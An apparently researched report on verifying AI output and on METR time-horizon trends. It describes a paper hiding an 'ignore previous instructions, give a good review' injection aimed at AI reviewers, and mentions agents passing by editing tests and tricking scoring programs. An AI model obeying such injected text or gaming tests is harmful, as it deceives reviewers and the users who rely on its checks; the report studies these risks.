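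### 722 manuscripts

The largest trial of this approach so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day the company withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

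None of the three withdrawn papers had been checked in Lean. This is only weak evidence that formal checking keeps such errors out, because all three withdrawals came from a single error. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a random paper would probably have been in an unformalised one. The better reason to trust the formalised proofs is that Lean checks every inference, so a sign error that broke an argument would have stopped the code from compiling.

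Many papers with Lean code still lack a formal proof of their main result. Xena counts about 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the code proved the conjecture. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena still listed this as a check that nobody had done systematically, though it gave no reason to expect failures.

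The amount of reading this requires varies a lot. One of the most important results excludes zeros of the Riemann zeta function from part of the region where they might lie. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, and Leech and colleagues conclude that it leaves little room for a mistake. By contrast, a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. If either is wrong, the proof fails, just as two further papers failed because of the sign error.

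Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or whether its author has given due credit, so someone still has to search the literature. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* observed that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited, and said that a person who knew of them and didn't credit them would be guilty of malpractice. The same question can arise for formalised work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that all ten solutions came with Lean certificates, at a time when mathematicians were already protesting about how AI companies use and attribute published research.

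Another objection to relying on Lean concerns what people know rather than what is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. On this view, a mathematician doesn't know that a theorem is true until they have studied the proof and found it convincing. Many mathematicians do want this from a proof, but someone who only needs to use the theorem can reasonably rely on Lean's verification without studying the proof.

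### Tests for code and sources for facts

Most software has no formal proof of correctness, so developers run it on selected inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose an agent writes a program to find the cheapest flight but forgets the bag fees. The program will pass every test in which the flight with the lowest fare also has the lowest total. The tests would expose the mistake only if they included a case like the three flights from the start of the report, where C has the lowest fare but B has the lowest total.

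In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues expanded the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, about 80-fold. For some models, the share of problems solved fell by more than 19%, because the added tests caught wrong programs that had passed the original ones. Those models are long out of date, but a modern model can also pass a test suite that leaves out the case it got wrong. The risk grows when a model keeps trying until a program passes, since that program may work on little besides the tested cases. An agent that can edit the tests can pass even more easily by changing them.

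Software can check a factual claim by looking it up in a trusted source. This works well for confirming that a court decision or journal article exists, but is less reliable for confirming that it supports the claim, because a real article can be cited for a claim that isn't in it. References can also be partly correct. The Retraction Watch page that includes *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial on academic freedom in which at least nine of 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. Some listed real scholars as authors of articles they hadn't written, so searching for the scholar's name alone would not have revealed the error.

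Giving a model access to documents while it writes is different from checking its answer afterwards. The legal research tools in Magesh's study retrieved real documents but still gave some hallucinated answers. Rejecting such an answer requires comparing each claim with the passage cited for it, which usually takes a person or another model.

### A second model as judge

A second model can review any work, even when no test exists for it. Lu and colleagues found that models benefit most from a checker from a different model family, presumably because it makes different mistakes. But the results of Humanity's First Exam showed that different models also make many of the same mistakes.

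Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options and random wrong answers, they would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies. If this still holds, choosing the two best models available is not the best way to get independent opinions.

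Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and a user accepts an answer only if both give it. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the user accepts a wrong answer on 0.6% of questions. But if the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5% of questions, and at the same 60% rate the user accepts a wrong answer on 3%. The check is still useful, since it catches 70% of the first model's errors, but it misses five times as many as it would if the errors were independent.

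A judge that reads text can also be manipulated by it. Retraction Watch describes a scientific paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph, telling any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a good review. The publisher retracted the paper. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it would reject a request for approval as an invalid proof step.

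### Work that only people can check

Often no program or source can settle whether a research plan, an animation or a client briefing is good. Even research mathematics has needed people to judge work that had no formal proof. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that people selected the best of a few attempts on some of the research-level problems the company tried in early 2026, so the quality of those submissions depended partly on human judgement.

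Whether such review is worthwhile depends on how long it takes compared with doing the job. If a job takes a person t hours, a review takes r hours, and a share q of the model's attempts are good enough, then reviewing every attempt and redoing the failures takes an average of

r + (1 − q) × t

hours per job. This is less than t only if q is greater than r/t. For an eight-hour job with a two-hour review, at least a quarter of the attempts have to be good enough. At 16%, roughly the best score on the Remote Labor Index in July, the average would be 8.7 hours, longer than having the person do everything. At 50% it would be six. The calculation is harsh on the model in assuming that a failed attempt is worthless, when a reviewer can often repair it, but generous in assuming that the reviewer finds every fault.

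Becker, Rush and colleagues measured some of the time that checking takes in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which reports an experiment by METR. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and could use AI tools on a randomly selected share of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Models have improved enormously since then, so the result doesn't show whether AI slows developers down today. Developers still lose time reading suggestions they reject, though this matters less as more of the suggestions are good.

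As model output gets cheaper, the reviewer's time becomes the main expense. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's mathematical results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If a mathematician needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 15 years, and each week of expert work would usually cost more than the model's attempt. Formalising a proof reduces this cost because the reviewer has to read only the statements and definitions, but there is no equivalent for a business plan.

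Human review also misses errors that are easy to find. An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and reported by Retraction Watch, found nonexistent references in roughly one in 277 papers from early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023. Presumably, several authors, an editor and at least one reviewer had seen most of these papers, and any of them could have looked up the reference.

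## Will these limits persist as models grow?

The limits have moved quickly so far, at least for software tasks whose results a program can check. In March 2025, the best public models succeeded roughly half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, the same success rate extended to tasks of up to 27 hours. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. Progress is harder to measure on work that needs judgement, where figures from inside AI companies suggest that agents can reliably handle only much shorter tasks. Whether the limits persist also depends on what grows, since "scale" can mean larger models, more reasoning training, more computation per answer or better tools.

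### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people are professionals with about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded at it, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. Each agent attempts each task six times. Programs score the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program.

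METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. In slightly simplified notation, the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person t hours is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which works out at h / 4^(1/b).

The horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

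At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks, even if a perfect checker picked out the successes.

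Horizons were growing more slowly when METR introduced the measure. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026, rather than 27.

### Half the time, or four times out of five

The horizons at 80% success are much shorter. The GPT-5 figures below are METR's, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The other figures are METR's estimates as of February 2026.

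| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | about 6 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

If a model's 50% horizon were 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be about five hours with a success curve shaped like GPT-5's, and about two hours with one shaped like Opus 4.6's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach any given length 9 to 14 months after the 50% horizon did.

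The gap matters most to people who want to delegate work without checking it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding whether to do so. Even an 80% success rate is low for many purposes, such as accounting, where few companies would accept errors in one of every five sets of books, particularly if nobody could tell which set was wrong.

The 80% figures are also less reliable than the 50% ones. METR (2026) explained in a January note that its curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model solves more of the very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks. This may partly explain Opus 4.6's ratio of 14.

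### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also included tasks that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

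Scoring arguments is a form of checking, so this result fits the earlier evidence that models are poor judges of work with no agreed right answer. But models have improved at designing tests. METR rated the best designs of a year ago "clearly below the bar", whereas newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". A design that meets the bar is presumably not always worth using. These grades are too coarse to give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

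### How reliable are the human times?

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measure shows almost nothing about real work. Part of the argument rests on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and ordinary jobs. In METR's tasks, a program can score every result, the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else, a single mistake rarely ruins the outcome, and little changes unless the agent changes it. When METR graded the original tasks for "messiness", no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. That figure is outdated because the models are from early 2025 or before, but METR's later work also found that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result.

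The human times are another weak point. Witkin calculates that the largest part of the original test had about three successful human attempts per task. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, though with bonuses for speed. They didn't know the software they were working on. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders. At those ratios, a task that METR lists as 27 hours might take someone who knows the project between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

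If every measured task time is too long by the same factor, the horizons shrink but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if that factor varies with task length. Witkin expects experts to reduce the times for long tasks the most. Suppose a task's proper length is proportional to the measured time raised to the power 0.8. A measured 27-fold rise in the horizon would then be a 14-fold rise after correction, and the doubling time would be 4.5 months instead of 3.6.

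Some of Witkin's own evidence supports the opposite conclusion. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so the lengths of the short tasks are overstated too. If that overhead takes up a smaller share of long tasks, the true range of task lengths is wider than it looks, and progress has been faster.

A reanalysis published on 29 November tested how much these uncertainties matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the small number of attempts per task, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no person completed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons moved more:

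- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A factor of 2.3 in either direction would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would also be wrong. This possible bias is untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

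A shortage of long tasks also made estimates less reliable earlier in the year. *How to game the METR plot* noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then mattered most, so getting one or two more right could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number of long ones, from 14 to 31. Even so, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, by then corrected to about 12 hours, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) said that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR also warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November update used new, longer tasks, which makes the 27-hour figure more meaningful than a similar number would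 have been in the spring.

Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some points on the chart than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty for models hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid progress up to early 2025 may have come from models passing through this range. The rise from one hour to 27 hours can't have, because it began above that range.

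### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Companies now publish figures on the work their staff give to agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", was more sober. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take people two to four hours. The two reports are compatible, because a system can complete some tasks that take people days and still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give it.

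In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses these figures and similar ones from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's trend badly overstates what agents can do. At 80% success, the horizons that Naam derives from benchmark results are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The horizons in *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario of very fast progress, are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

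The figures of 33 and 41 compare internal work with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score from many benchmarks, not with horizons that METR measured. In another comparison, Naam gives an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But METR's own measurements in November reached about 27 hours only at 50% success. If the corresponding 80% horizon is two to five hours, as estimated above, it is roughly 10 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 133 times.

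METR's human times are also for outsiders new to the project, while OpenAI's, judging by the description, are for its own researchers. If so, the 5- to 18-fold difference in time between outsiders and maintainers could explain much of the remaining gap. That figure comes from a single codebase, so it is only a rough guide.

METR also removes broken tasks, whereas a researcher may ask an agent for something impossible or something that depends on a conversation the agent never saw. Even a few such requests greatly reduce the 80% horizon. The table assumes an agent that completes half of feasible ten-hour tasks and has a constant chance of failing in each hour of human work (the half-life model from the section on long tasks).

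| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 10% | 8.5 hours | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| 15% | 7.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| 19% | 7.0 hours | 11 minutes |

At 20% or more, the agent has no 80% horizon at all, however good it is.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. Impossible requests explain this less easily, because in the example, doubling the agent's ability still doubles its 80% horizon if the share of impossible requests stays the same. A better explanation might be that people give agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI says its agents are handling increasingly complex tasks, so October's agents faced a different mix of work from June's. METR's tests avoid this problem because every model gets the same tasks.

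The benchmark is better for comparing models over time, and the internal data for deciding how much work to hand over today. OpenAI has found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

There is little comparable information about Anthropic. METR's staff saw internal evidence for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative.

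### What is growing?

Scaling originally meant training a larger model on more text. Since 2024, developers have also expanded reasoning training, let models write much longer chains of thought, and given them tools. These changes have affected different failures.

In the running-sum experiment, larger models stayed correct for longer but still became more error-prone after seeing their own mistakes, while models with reasoning training did not. More computation per answer helps with arithmetic and rules, but it did little for Gemini 4 Carbon when it had to interpret pictures. Tools can let a model avoid a difficulty without removing it. For example, a model that could not list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle could write a short program that listed them. Finding the same flaw in larger models therefore does not show that it will persist under other kinds of scaling.

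Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures of progress and found that three had accelerated: the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The data fit best when reasoning models had their own straight line, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models. METR's horizons were on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line there means doubling at regular intervals. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024 and found that the best score had since grown almost twice as fast as before.

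The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In this test, models write machine-learning programs, with five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on this kind of restricted setting. The evidence is limited because the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

Reasoning training, heavier use of reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought all arrived within a few months of one another, so the analysis can't show which mattered most. It does suggest that the faster progress of the last two years did not come from model size alone.

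### When larger models were less truthful

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is still cited as evidence that scaling makes models worse. It tested models on 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The larger models had learned to imitate human text more accurately, including its myths.

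Post-training has improved scores on *TruthfulQA* much more than size has. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the test, but that it did much better after further training on human judgements of its answers.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The later models gave more right answers, but they also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers to many that earlier models had avoided. They still failed some easy questions, so users could not simply trust the answers at any level of difficulty.

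Newer models do not follow this pattern consistently. The best net score on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, has risen steeply in about a year, so wrong answers have not increased as much as right ones. Leading models such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, which looks more like a result of training than of size. The worry about easy questions is better supported, since even the best models fail some questions on Humanity's First Exam when they have to be right every time.

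### Why the limits might persist

Progress has been fastest where a program can mark the answer, plausibly because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a test suite or an answer key can supply millions of them with little effort. Nobody can do that for the choice of a research direction, whose value may take years to become clear. If this kind of training caused the acceleration, there is no reason to assume that it will extend to work without such a reward. The METR tasks that need judgement, the lack of acceleration on WeirdML and the figures from inside OpenAI are all consistent with this.

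The acceleration might also end in mathematics and programming. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it made up a small share of their computing budgets. Once it takes up a large share, it can only grow about as fast as the whole budget. The 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown yet, but the trend alone can't show when reinforcement learning will run out of room to expand this quickly.

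Self-verification could become harder as models improve, because the obvious errors disappear first. The stronger of Jain's two models had the larger gap between how many right answers it wrote and how many it picked. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, but the finding that checkers miss a larger share of errors from strong models than from weak ones supports the same conclusion.

Rare errors may also outlast the big improvements. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many very short tasks and a few faulty ones would distort the result. Its curves can still give a rough idea. For a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success, the 99% horizon would be about six minutes on a curve shaped like GPT-5's, and 16 seconds on one shaped like Opus 4.6's. If the shape and the current pace both held, 99% success on eight-hour tasks would be two to a little over three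 years away. (These are extrapolations far beyond the data.)

Being able to handle longer tasks at the same success rate doesn't reduce the need to check a model's work, because the failures get bigger. When an agent fails at one in five 25-minute tasks, each failure leaves a small amount of work to fix. If it fails just as often at five-hour tasks, the faulty result is much longer, and finding the mistake takes more time and probably more expertise.

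### Why they might not

The same arithmetic also supports the view that these limits will not persist. Because the length of task a model can complete grows roughly in inverse proportion to its error rate per step, small gains in accuracy per step let it complete much longer tasks. A wait of only two or three years for 99% reliability would also suggest that the limit is temporary.

Several failures that once looked built in have shrunk or disappeared. Reasoning training removed self-conditioning on the running sum and most of the blind spot for a model's own mistakes. The reasoning models that Apple tested in 2025 broke down as puzzles grew, while the strongest models of late 2026 solved every sliding puzzle in Cheng and Ling's test. The puzzles differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. But those who inferred "fundamental barriers" from the earlier failures had generalized from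 one generation of models to all language models.

METR found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though with very different time horizons. Even at designing new tests, where models trailed badly, they went from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year. When models start far behind in a field, they can seem to be making no progress even as they improve.

Very long tasks might be easier than their length suggests. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that few projects are intrinsically a year long. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month of work usually splits into smaller pieces, and companies routinely divide projects that take years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign the pieces to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might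 itself take two months, and people benefit from understanding the whole. But agents are cheap to run and can do tedious work without tiring, so they can keep far more detailed records than a human team would.

A fixed success rate may also be too high a standard for long tasks, because people often fail at them too. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore compares models with the human success rate at each length, and argues that METR's usual figures understate the rate of progress. A model that beat people at every length would have no finite horizon on this measure, which is one reason not to take the number in the title literally. The post acknowledges that the comparison depends heavily on how motivated and well chosen the human testers were.

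AI may also be speeding up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence but thought AI had probably caused much of this acceleration.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Early in 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, predicted that AI agents would eventually be worth trillions, but not that year or in the next two, and probably not that decade, "except in narrow use cases". He expected 2025 to bring only demos, which would not work very reliably.

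The part of Marcus's forecast about demos was wrong for software. Coding agents were commercial products by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI's researchers were using them throughout the day, often several at once. The part about reliability has held up better, since agents inside OpenAI still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks. The forecast also made an exception for narrow uses, although software engineering is a very large one. The rest of the forecast runs to the end of the decade and will be hard to settle even then, because it sets no threshold for "reliable".

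Marcus's reasoning has held up less well than his forecast. He argued that nobody could build reliable agents without first solving hallucination. Developers have not solved it, but agents have become useful anyway, largely in work where tests and other outside checks expose many hallucinations.

Forecasts of very fast progress have also been too high. According to a reader's reply in tdo's thread, the steepest curve in *AI 2027* put the horizon at 80% success at four hours by the end of 2025. METR's February 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6 was about one hour. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than before but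 without a sudden jump.

Cotra made two forecasts of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, and the earlier one looks closer so far. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. In March, after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, Cotra decided that this forecast had been much too low and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours. The November tasks were new and harder, so a model might have scored higher on tasks like the old ones, but the figure would have to be nearly four times as high to match the March guess.

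Extrapolating the trend has worked better than predicting either a ceiling or a sudden leap, but it can't show how long the trend will last. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable models of progress fit METR's earlier data about equally well but give very different forecasts.
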